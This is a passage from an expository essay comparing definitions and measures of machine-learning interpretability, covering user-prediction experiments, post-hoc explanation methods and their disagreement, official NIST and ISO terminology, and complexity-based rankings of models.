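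The other restriction is to fix the user. If *h* stands for the answers a particular loan officer would actually give, nobody can replace her with a copy of the model, and how interpretable the model is to her becomes an empirical question.

However, the 2025 definition omits the 2016 requirement that users predict results "efficiently", so it sets no limit on their effort. A patient officer with a pencil could correctly predict the output of the linear model with 1,000 coefficients for every input, taking five and a half hours each time. The model would be fully interpretable to her under the 2025 definition, although hardly anyone would call it that.

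The definition also shows a risk in interpreting a complex model through a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate it. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the user's predictions then have to match the surrogate's outputs, and the surrogate's outputs have to match the original model's. If each match holds for 90% of inputs, the user may be right about the original on only 80%.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

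In June 2026, several of the same researchers published a theory that puts the user's limits back in. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, begin by stating what counts as interpretable for a chosen user, who could be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. They then derive conditions on the model. The user they work with has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how well each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. They set three conditions for this user:

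- **The model and the user must agree on concepts.** If enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too. The amount doesn't matter.
- **The output must depend only on the shared concepts.** Turning the apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so it must not change the prediction.
- **The model must combine concepts in a way the user can handle.** If the user can handle only linear functions, the output at any point must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side. The function *f(c) = c* passes, since the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The function *f(c) = c²* fails, since the average of 4 and 16 is 10, not 9.

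Each condition has a formula that measures how badly a model violates it, so the theory gives three measurements, whereas the 2025 definition had a single question about matching answers. Designers can add these measurements to the quantity that training minimises, much as Rudin does with model size, or choose a model structure that cannot violate the conditions. In controlled experiments, models trained with the added measurements satisfied the conditions only approximately, and only on data like the training data.

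Barbiero and colleagues also measured existing models. They asked Qwen2.5, a language model, to write out its reasoning with its answers, and tested whether the next word it produced depended on that reasoning. The scores were above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that the condition holds and 1 is the worst violation. Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, did much better. About 500 of those concepts accounted for nearly all of what drove its predictions, although Barbiero and colleagues note that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect. When they cut the number to 16, the model performed worse. All these tests are functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, because the user is a mathematical description, not a person.

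They claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They trained small language models on simple stories, and the one that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an ordinary model. Adding a second component, called a residual, closed most of the gap by supplying information that the concepts lacked.

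But a user who knows only the concepts can't predict what the residual will contribute. If the designers build the residual carefully, she can predict how the output will change when a concept changes, which is valuable. But she still can't predict the output itself, so the more accurate model does not meet the 2016 standard.

### Experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of these ideas on people. It argues that researchers can measure interpretability only indirectly, by varying a model's design and seeing how people's behaviour changes. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

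The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked. The two-feature model was:

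*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients, according to an analysis that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned in advance. So on the view that interpretability is what a user can predict, revealing a model's workings can make it less interpretable.

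Being able to predict the model did not make people rely on it more. There was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model in how closely participants' own estimates followed the predictions. On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's prediction.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a mistake by the model. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from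 the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave similar results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and could then revise their estimates. Again they were no more inclined to follow the simple, visible model, but people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layouts in the earlier experiments, and that thinking about each apartment first had prevented this. To test the idea, they showed half of another 800 people a warning that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

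These results are evidence against the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its errors, but they don't refute it. That assumption is part of Rudin's case for publishing models like COMPAS. The participants were laypeople earning at most $2.50, and their only task was pricing apartments. A judge who studies a model before using it is in a different position. The researchers, who were looking for a flaw, found one by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that.

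### A survey on formulas

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to build a stand-in for interpretability, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions asked for a formula's output or graph, and others asked how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. Students and staff at the researchers' institutes and people on social media submitted 334 responses to sets of eight questions, for a total of 2,672 answers.

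Each kind of formula got a score, which was the share of correct answers multiplied by the respondents' average confidence. If 80% of the answers were correct and confidence averaged two thirds of the maximum, the score was 53%. Virgolin and colleagues then fitted a linear model to predict the score:

*score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings*

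Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another.

The formula 3x + 2y + 1 has a size of 9 and four operations, all arithmetic, so its predicted score is 75.3%. The formula sin(cos(x)) has a size of 3, but it contains two non-arithmetic operations and one nesting, which lower its predicted score to 66.2%. Symbolic regression commonly penalizes size alone, which would favor the second formula.

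Virgolin and colleagues used the score to guide a search for formulas on 13 datasets. They report that, at the same level of trade-off, the formulas were either as accurate as those from a search that minimised size or significantly more accurate.

The score is a rough guide, explaining only about half of the variation in people's results. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would get a quarter of the answers right. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled questions about simulatability and decomposability, which Lipton keeps apart. On this view, a formula's interpretability should depend on who is reading it, but the study had too few respondents to separate experts from beginners, so the score describes an average respondent.

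### Later studies of prediction

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) summarizes several. In one with 77 participants, people who could see explanations and correct the system understood it 50% better than people with a black box, and could fix its mistakes. In another, heat maps helped people identify which features of an input a model is sensitive to, but gave them limited help in predicting how the model would classify new cases.

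More recent work applies the same test to language models that explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a stricter version in which people read the explanation of one answer and then predict the model's answers to different questions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), that paper showed that models' explanations are inconsistent when the input changes. A 2025 follow-up found that explanations help more on tasks that need skill than on tasks that need knowledge.

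Experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use a language model in place of the user. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes tests with both people and language models as judges. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A judge with good prior knowledge of a subject may predict the right output without using the explanation.

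People can also predict a model's answer without knowing how the model works. Anyone who knows that Ana's parent and spouse are Catholic could guess TransE's answer about her religion without knowing that the model measures distances. In the apartment experiments, participants who couldn't see the coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layouts, and their guesses about its predictions were too low. Common sense is a good guide to a model only when the model behaves sensibly, so unusual cases are a better test of whether a user understands it.

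## The view that understandable explanations are enough

Another common view is that a model's workings can stay hidden as long as it comes with reasons people can use. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the model turned her down and what she could change, but she doesn't need to predict its other decisions.

Owners have reasons to hide their models. Publishing a model gives away a trade secret, and some people argue that applicants would game a model they could read. Lipton notes that people already game American credit scores, for example by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy.

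### Four kinds of system

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, distinguish four kinds of system by what they offer the user.

An opaque system gives an output without showing how it got there. For example, a bank's software might print only "declined". The model may be secret, or people may be unable to understand it even if they can read it.

Doran and colleagues call a system interpretable if the user can study and understand how its mathematics turns inputs into outputs. They give regression models and decision trees as examples, and think that most users probably cannot interpret a deep network. Their use of "interpretable" is thus close to "transparent".

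A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words but sometimes pictures. For example, loan software might print "declined: high debt, new job". The applicant then has to work out how these words connect her application to the decision, perhaps by reasoning that someone with large repayments and an insecure job could easily fall behind.

A truly explainable system would do that reasoning itself. Doran and colleagues suggest adding a reasoning engine and a store of knowledge about how the symbols are related. For the query about Ana's religion, a comprehensible system might answer "Catholic" and print "parent" and "Ben". A truly explainable one would also store the facts that Ben is Catholic and that children usually share a parent's religion, and would derive the answer from them. Doran and colleagues want the system to do the reasoning because users with different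 background knowledge may otherwise explain the same decision differently.

A comprehensible system can still be opaque. If a vendor keeps the loan software secret, the applicant can still make sense of "high debt, new job" without knowing how the software made its calculation. Doran and colleagues compare this with a doctor, who tells a patient what the tests indicate but explains the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis to colleagues. They think an incomplete explanation may even be better for the patient, for example if it leaves out worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

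Comprehensibility comes in degrees, depending on how easily a user can make sense of the symbols. Doran and colleagues regard both comprehensible and interpretable systems as improvements on opaque ones, suited to different users and purposes, and do not rank one above the other.

Their definition also doesn't require the symbols to reflect the model's calculation. Software that printed "high debt" after every rejection would be easy to comprehend, even if the model had based its decision on the applicant's postcode. A reasoning engine would not fix this, because it could correctly derive "declined" from "high debt" and still give the wrong reason for the model's decision.

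### Michie's three criteria

The idea that a learning system should put what it has learned into symbols is much older. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises as follows:

- **Weak:** the system predicts more accurately with more data.
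- **Strong:** it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

Each criterion includes the one before it, so the criteria form a scale. TransE meets only the weak criterion, because it learns vectors rather than symbolic hypotheses. A system that learns Horn rules can meet the strong criterion, but whether it also meets the ultra-strong one depends on what people can do with the rules.

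Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) write in *Ultra-strong machine learning* that Michie judged learning systems on two axes, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. Definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy, which was easier to measure, and this eventually favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. Muggleton and colleagues therefore proposed a way to measure comprehensibility. People from a given population briefly study a learned definition, then classify new cases without looking at it again. Their average accuracy is the definition's comprehensibility for that population. If 20 people classify ten cases each and get 160 of the 200 right, the comprehensibility is 0.8. For the system to meet the ultra-strong criterion, these people would also have to score higher than people who had seen only the training data.

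The ultra-strong criterion differs from testing whether a user can predict the model, because it measures the user's performance on the task itself. Suppose the rule about parents gives the wrong religion for one person in ten. Someone who follows the rule will always predict the output of a system based on it, but will be wrong about those people's religion. If others do better just by studying the data, the system fails the criterion even though it is predictable.

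*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question, and that AI systems built for science should aim to meet this criterion. It credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

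### Post-hoc explanations

Michie's strong criterion concerns what the system itself has learned. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure instead, and Lipton describes four common kinds.

Text explanations give reasons in words. In one system, a first model chooses actions and a second model turns the first model's internal state into a description of its strategy. The second model learns from human players' explanations, so its descriptions may sound plausible without being faithful to the first model.

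Visualisations show what a model has learned. One technique places a network's high-dimensional vectors on a flat map, so that similar items tend to appear close together. Another alters a picture to activate chosen units in an image classifier more strongly. When researchers tried this, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included many animals.

Local explanations describe what the output depends on near a single input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

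Explanations by example point to similar cases. If a diagnostic model classifies a tumour as malignant, the explanation might show the tumours whose internal representations are nearest to that tumour's. For TransE, it could list the people whose vectors are closest to Ana's.

The case for understandable explanations rests partly on how people explain themselves. Nobody can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain, and Lipton says that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. People may also reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. Their explanations can still be useful. For example, a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper learns more from the adviser's reasons than from the name of a conference alone.

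The other main argument is that nobody has to give up accuracy. A bank can train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. Some kinds of post-hoc explanation work better for deep networks than for linear models, because deep networks learn rich representations that people can visualise or search for similar cases.

However, the comparison with people also counts against post-hoc explanations. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, observe that people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, but that we don't generally accept these rationalisations as adequate explanations. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. If developers optimise explanations to satisfy users, they may produce plausible but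 misleading ones, even unintentionally.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes, by which she means surrogate models that imitate them, must be wrong. If a surrogate were completely faithful, it could replace the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. She concludes that if people can't tell whether an explanation is correct, they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

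The bank can find some of these errors. If it runs both models on 1,000 applicants and they disagree about 100, it knows not to give those 100 the surrogate's explanation. (The applicants can't make this check if the model is secret.) But the explanation may still be wrong for some of the other 900, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the tool's scores. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that uses race could then predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS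 calculates them. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions".

An explanation can also be correct but give too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not why it would classify the image as a dog rather than a flute.

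Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that whoever deploys a black box should have to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The paper predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. That seems right, since proving that no comparable interpretable model exists is much harder than trying a few and failing.

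### Explanations that are selective but true

Rudin's argument that a faithful explanation could replace the model applies to explanations that cover every case. An explanation of one decision can leave out most of the model and still be true.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, partly agree with Rudin about surrogates. They compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where an approximation fails can use it safely, but it may mislead a layperson.

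They recommend paying more attention to how people explain things to each other. Drawing on Miller's 2017 review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, they describe everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, expect one or two causes instead of the full list, and adapt what they say to the listener. The rejected applicant, for example, would ask why they were rejected rather than approved.

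A contrastive explanation of her case would name a small change to her application that would have reversed the decision. One method searches for the changed application *c* that minimises

*λ × (model's score for c − target score)² + distance between c and the original*

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. Raising λ increases the penalty for a miss, which pushes the search towards applications that reach the target.

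Suppose the bank approves scores of 50 or more and the applicant got 44. Let λ be 1, and measure distance in thousands of dollars.

| Change to the application | Model's score | Penalty for missing 50 | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| $1,000 less debt | 47 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| $2,000 less debt | 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $6,000 more income | 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with $2,000 less debt. This explanation is exactly true of the model, because the bank ran the model with the lower debt to find out. But it could not replace the model, because it doesn't cover other applicants.

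Besold and Uckelman also think that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. If police looking for a blue car find that it is red, "someone painted it" explains the colour to them, but a physics class would want to know about wavelengths of light. They require an explanation to be relevant to the question, to help the listener act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true. The sentence about the applicant's debt helps her act in a more informed way, but "the algorithm said no" does not, even if it is a reason for the rejection.

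Rudin doesn't think contrastive explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which change would be easiest *for her*, and the bank's measure of distance may not reflect this. She might find it easier to earn $6,000 more than to pay off $2,000 of debt. The bank would have to ask about her circumstances, and her answer could change once she started looking for a better job.

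Someone who can choose which reasons to give can also hide others. If a different postcode would have got the applicant the loan too, the bank could mention only the debt. Its explanation would be true, but she would not learn that the model treats people differently by neighbourhood. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the explanation may use it to discourage people from contesting a decision. They want explanations to be part of a dialogue in which people can question whether the decision was justified. A contrastive explanation is therefore a good way to learn what one could have changed, but a poor way to find out whether the model is fair.

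### When explanation methods disagree

Many popular explanation methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the output. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They were more concerned about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

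Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same rejection, and each lists its top four features, with a plus for those that favoured approval and a minus for those that counted against it:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Years in job (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 4 | Home ownership (+) | Income (−) |

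Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, which here is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. Debt and age qualify, so it is 0.5. Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign, whatever their position. Debt and income qualify, so it is also 0.5. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Only debt qualifies, so it is 0.25.

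Two further measures compare how the two methods order features chosen by the user, such as debt, income and age. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Here they disagree only on the order of income and age, so they agree on two of the three pairs, or two thirds. The standard rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and is 0.5 here.

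Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models of tables, text and images. Two, LIME and KernelSHAP, vary the input and measure how the output changes. The other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with twenty features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement on the top 11 words in each text was below 0.1 for most pairs.

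On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which treated patches of the picture as features, was 0.90. Between two of the gradient methods, which worked on single pixels, it was 0.001. The amount of disagreement may therefore depend heavily on what counts as a feature.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be exactly right about the model. The apartment model from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The plain gradient method returns these two coefficients, so it ranks bathrooms first. Gradient × Input multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. For an apartment with one bathroom and 700 square feet, it gives $350,000 for the bathroom and $700,000 for the floor area, so it ranks area first. The plain gradient shows the effect of adding one unit of each feature, while Gradient × Input shows how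 much each feature contributes to this apartment's price. These two methods were among the pairs that consistently disagreed in Krishna and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data.

In other cases, no single set of weights is adequate. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who identifies an insect with six legs and four wings as a bee. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs *and* no wings. It is unclear whether her belief depends on the legs, the wings or a little on both, and a linear approximation can't represent how they work together. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with model complexity. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

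Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between methods. In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. The researchers had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement. When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for Gradient × Input. Some preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that reveals a flaw in the model may well look wrong. Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work, and 12 of them either used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them. The study's figure of 86% for this group is therefore based on only 14 people.

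When explanations disagree, it is hard to measure which is more faithful because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, the true importance of each feature is usually unknown. Another test is to remove the features an explanation lists as important, retrain the model and check how much worse it performs. This requires access to the model, which people who rely on post-hoc explanations often lack, so keeping a system closed makes its explanations harder to check.

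*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. Developers can then control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be wrong, because two methods can pick out the same misleading features.

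## Whether there can be one definition and one scale of degrees

"Interpretable" has a different meaning under the transparency, prediction and explanation views, so a model can rank high under one and low under another. Some writers conclude that nobody should look for a definition at all.

### The case against a definition

The philosopher Krishnan takes this position in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She considers the concept ill defined and thinks the problems people hope to solve with it often have other solutions. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who summarise her argument in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), also report a worry that if people define the problem as a lack of interpretability, they will look only for ways to make models more transparent.

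For example, suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model uses applicants' postcodes. It could take 1,000 past applications, change only the postcode on each, and count how many decisions change. This answers the bank's question even if nobody understands what the model computes.

Such tests work less well when people don't know what to look for. Rudin's team had no list of errors to test for in New York's electrical grid data, and found them partly because they could read their models. Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded that other solutions exist, but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability, especially while researchers keep confusing it with related terms.

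Murphy (2023) makes the narrower claim that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues cite this claim as a challenge to their own project. Their equation, which compares a user's answers with a model's, is mathematical, and it is universal in the sense that it applies to any model. But it gives no result until someone specifies the user and the translation, and people who specify them differently can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Murphy therefore seems to be right if a universal definition has to give everyone the same ranking.

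### Explanation, understanding and interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues blame much of the confusion on people treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as one thing.

Erasmus and colleagues take their idea of explanation from the philosophy of science. On one well-known account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and some facts. For instance, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. They argue that this account applies equally to neural networks. One can deduce the output of the small loan network from its input and weights in 36 steps. A network with ten million weights might need 20 million steps, but the deduction would be just as valid. They conclude that complexity doesn't make a model less explainable, and argue that the same holds on three other standard accounts. On one of these,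 explaining a result means identifying the parts and activities that produce it, which in a network are its nodes and layers and the signals between them.

Understanding requires an explanation, but it also depends on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, and most people will understand an explanation less as it gets longer. Erasmus and colleagues therefore say that where greater accuracy leads to a loss, the loss is in understanding rather than explainability.

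Interpretation, in their sense, means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue uses a variable *v*. Someone who finds out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on a scan can replace the letter with those words. They could also narrow the explanation to a single patient or replace it with a simpler approximation.

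Nearly every model counts as explainable under this scheme, so the word can no longer be used to rank models. A rejected applicant who received a printout of all 20 million steps would have an explanation by this standard, though she would probably deny that it was one. Some philosophers agree with her because they think an explanation has to give its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and often do so while learning. Both sides can accept that understanding comes in degrees and varies from person to person, which is what matters for ranking models.

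### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates explainability from interpretability, but defines them differently. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a 2023 framework for managing AI risks, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's intended purpose. In the framework, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

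Gambhir and colleagues use the two words in nearly the opposite way. They use interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for how that structure relates to existing scientific knowledge. They note that physicists often use the words interchangeably. Erasmus and colleagues say that Miller also equates them, and Mittelstadt and colleagues rely on Miller's review of everyday explanation.

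Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its loan model is "interpretable but not explainable". Under NIST's definitions, this means the staff know what a score of 44 means for an applicant but not how the model calculated it. Under Gambhir and colleagues' definitions, it means the staff can follow the calculation but can't connect it with anything economists know about default. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definitions, the claim makes no sense, because an interpretation has to start from an explanation. The claim is also contradictory if the two words are synonyms.

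The disagreement also affects whether a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues say that, in general, it cannot, because people have to identify part of a model's behaviour before they can relate it to what they know. NIST treats the two as distinct characteristics that support each other, so a bank could fully document a model's mechanisms and still leave applicants unsure what their scores mean.

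NIST (2021) drew on psychology experiments about how people interpret numbers and comprehend what they read to argue that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements. In its view, interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. NIST's draft taxonomy of AI risk (2021) similarly defined explainability as whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability as whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. The draft defined transparency as whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, but by 2023 NIST was using the term for how much information about a system is available to the people who deal with it.

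In a technical specification published in September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC instead adopted "explainability" as an umbrella term, acknowledging "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field (ISO/IEC, 2025). They define explainability as a property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. An umbrella term is practical because companies have to comply with regulations whichever word the regulators chose. But NIST assigns reasons to interpretability, so a company that follows both documents will use two names for much the same thing.

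### Four systems on four scales

Even if everyone used the same words, they would still need to agree on which models are more interpretable. Four ways of predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan show how far the proposed scales agree:

- a decision tree of depth 3;
- a linear model with 1,000 coefficients;
- a deep network with ten million weights, which the bank has published;
- a closed system, whose vendor keeps the model secret but prints a rule with each decision, such as "decline anyone with debt over $20,000 and less than a year in their job".

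Assume that the printed rules are honest, meaning that the closed system learned them from data and applied them.

Lipton's scale of simulatability orders the models by how long a person would need to work through each one. At ten seconds a step, the tree takes half a minute, the linear model 5.5 hours and the deep network more than six years. The closed system comes last because nobody outside the company can work through it at all.

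In Doran and colleagues' terms, the tree and the linear model are interpretable, the closed system is comprehensible, and the deep network is opaque to most users. The deep network therefore ranks last, and the other three have no order among them.

All four meet Michie's weak criterion if they predict better with more data. The tree and the closed system also meet the strong criterion because both present what they learned as rules. The linear model and the deep network present only numbers, although one could argue that a formula with 1,000 terms is symbolic too. If the closed system printed just "high debt, new job", it would fail the strong criterion because those words describe one applicant rather than what the system learned. It would still be comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense.

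The last column of the table is a guess, because only an experiment could show how well users predict each system. A loan officer could memorise the tree. After a month with the closed system, she would probably know the rules it uses most. The 1,000 coefficients might not help her at all, since in the apartment experiments people who saw eight coefficients predicted the model worse than people who saw none. She would have to rely on common sense, as she would with the deep network.

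| System | Lipton (simulatability) | Doran and colleagues | Michie | User's predictions (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 1st | Interpretable | Strong | 1st |
| Linear model, 1,000 coefficients | 2nd | Interpretable | Weak | Joint 3rd |
| Deep network | 3rd | Opaque | Weak | Joint 3rd |
| Closed system with printed rules | 4th | Comprehensible | Strong | 2nd |

The tree ranks above the deep network on all four scales, but no other pair has one model that ranks higher on all four. The linear model ranks above the deep network on two scales and ties with it on the other two.

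The worst conflicts involve the closed system. It ranks below both the deep network and the linear model on Lipton's scale. It ranks above the deep network on the other three scales, and above the linear model on Michie's and probably for the loan officer's predictions. Lipton is concerned with what a person who has the model can do with it, whereas Doran and colleagues and Michie are concerned with what the system gives its user. These are different properties, so a better definition of either would not remove the conflict.

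The prediction view can also rank the same models differently depending on how much time the loan officer has for each prediction. If she can take as long as she likes, as Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 definition allows, the linear model is as interpretable as the tree and more interpretable than the closed system, because she may never have seen the closed system's rarer rules.

### Ranking models by how hard it is to answer questions about them

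One attempt to avoid these disputes measures the work done by a computer rather than a person. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose that one type of model is more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with less work. They consider models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and mainly study three questions, which they call queries.

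Suppose a bank approves a loan for anyone with at least 5 points. A job is worth 4 points, a record without defaults 3, low debt 2, and owning a home 1. An applicant who meets all four criteria scores 10 and gets the loan.

The **smallest change** is the fewest features one would have to flip to reverse the decision. Here it is two, because the applicant would still have 6 points without her job, but only 3 if she also lacked a clean record.

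The **smallest sufficient reason** is the smallest set of her features that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the others. Here it is her job and her clean record, which give her 7 points by themselves, and no single feature is enough.

**Counting completions** means fixing some features and counting how many of the possible applicants who share them get the loan. Of the eight possible applicants with a job, seven get the loan. The exception is the one with a past default, high debt and no home.

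The points system is a perceptron, a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons with multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with hidden layers) and free binary decision diagrams. These diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but no path tests the same feature twice.

A query is easy if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, which means that doubling the size of the model multiplies the time by at most some fixed factor, such as 8. For hard queries, every known method can take exponential time, although nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Some hard queries are NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer but may take very long to find one. Others are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and for these even checking a proposed answer is hard. Others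 are #P-complete and require the computer to count solutions, which computer scientists generally believe is harder still.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Counting completions | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

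Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, but counting completions is harder. Finding the smallest change is equally difficult for both. None of these three tasks is easier for multilayer networks than for perceptrons or decision diagrams.

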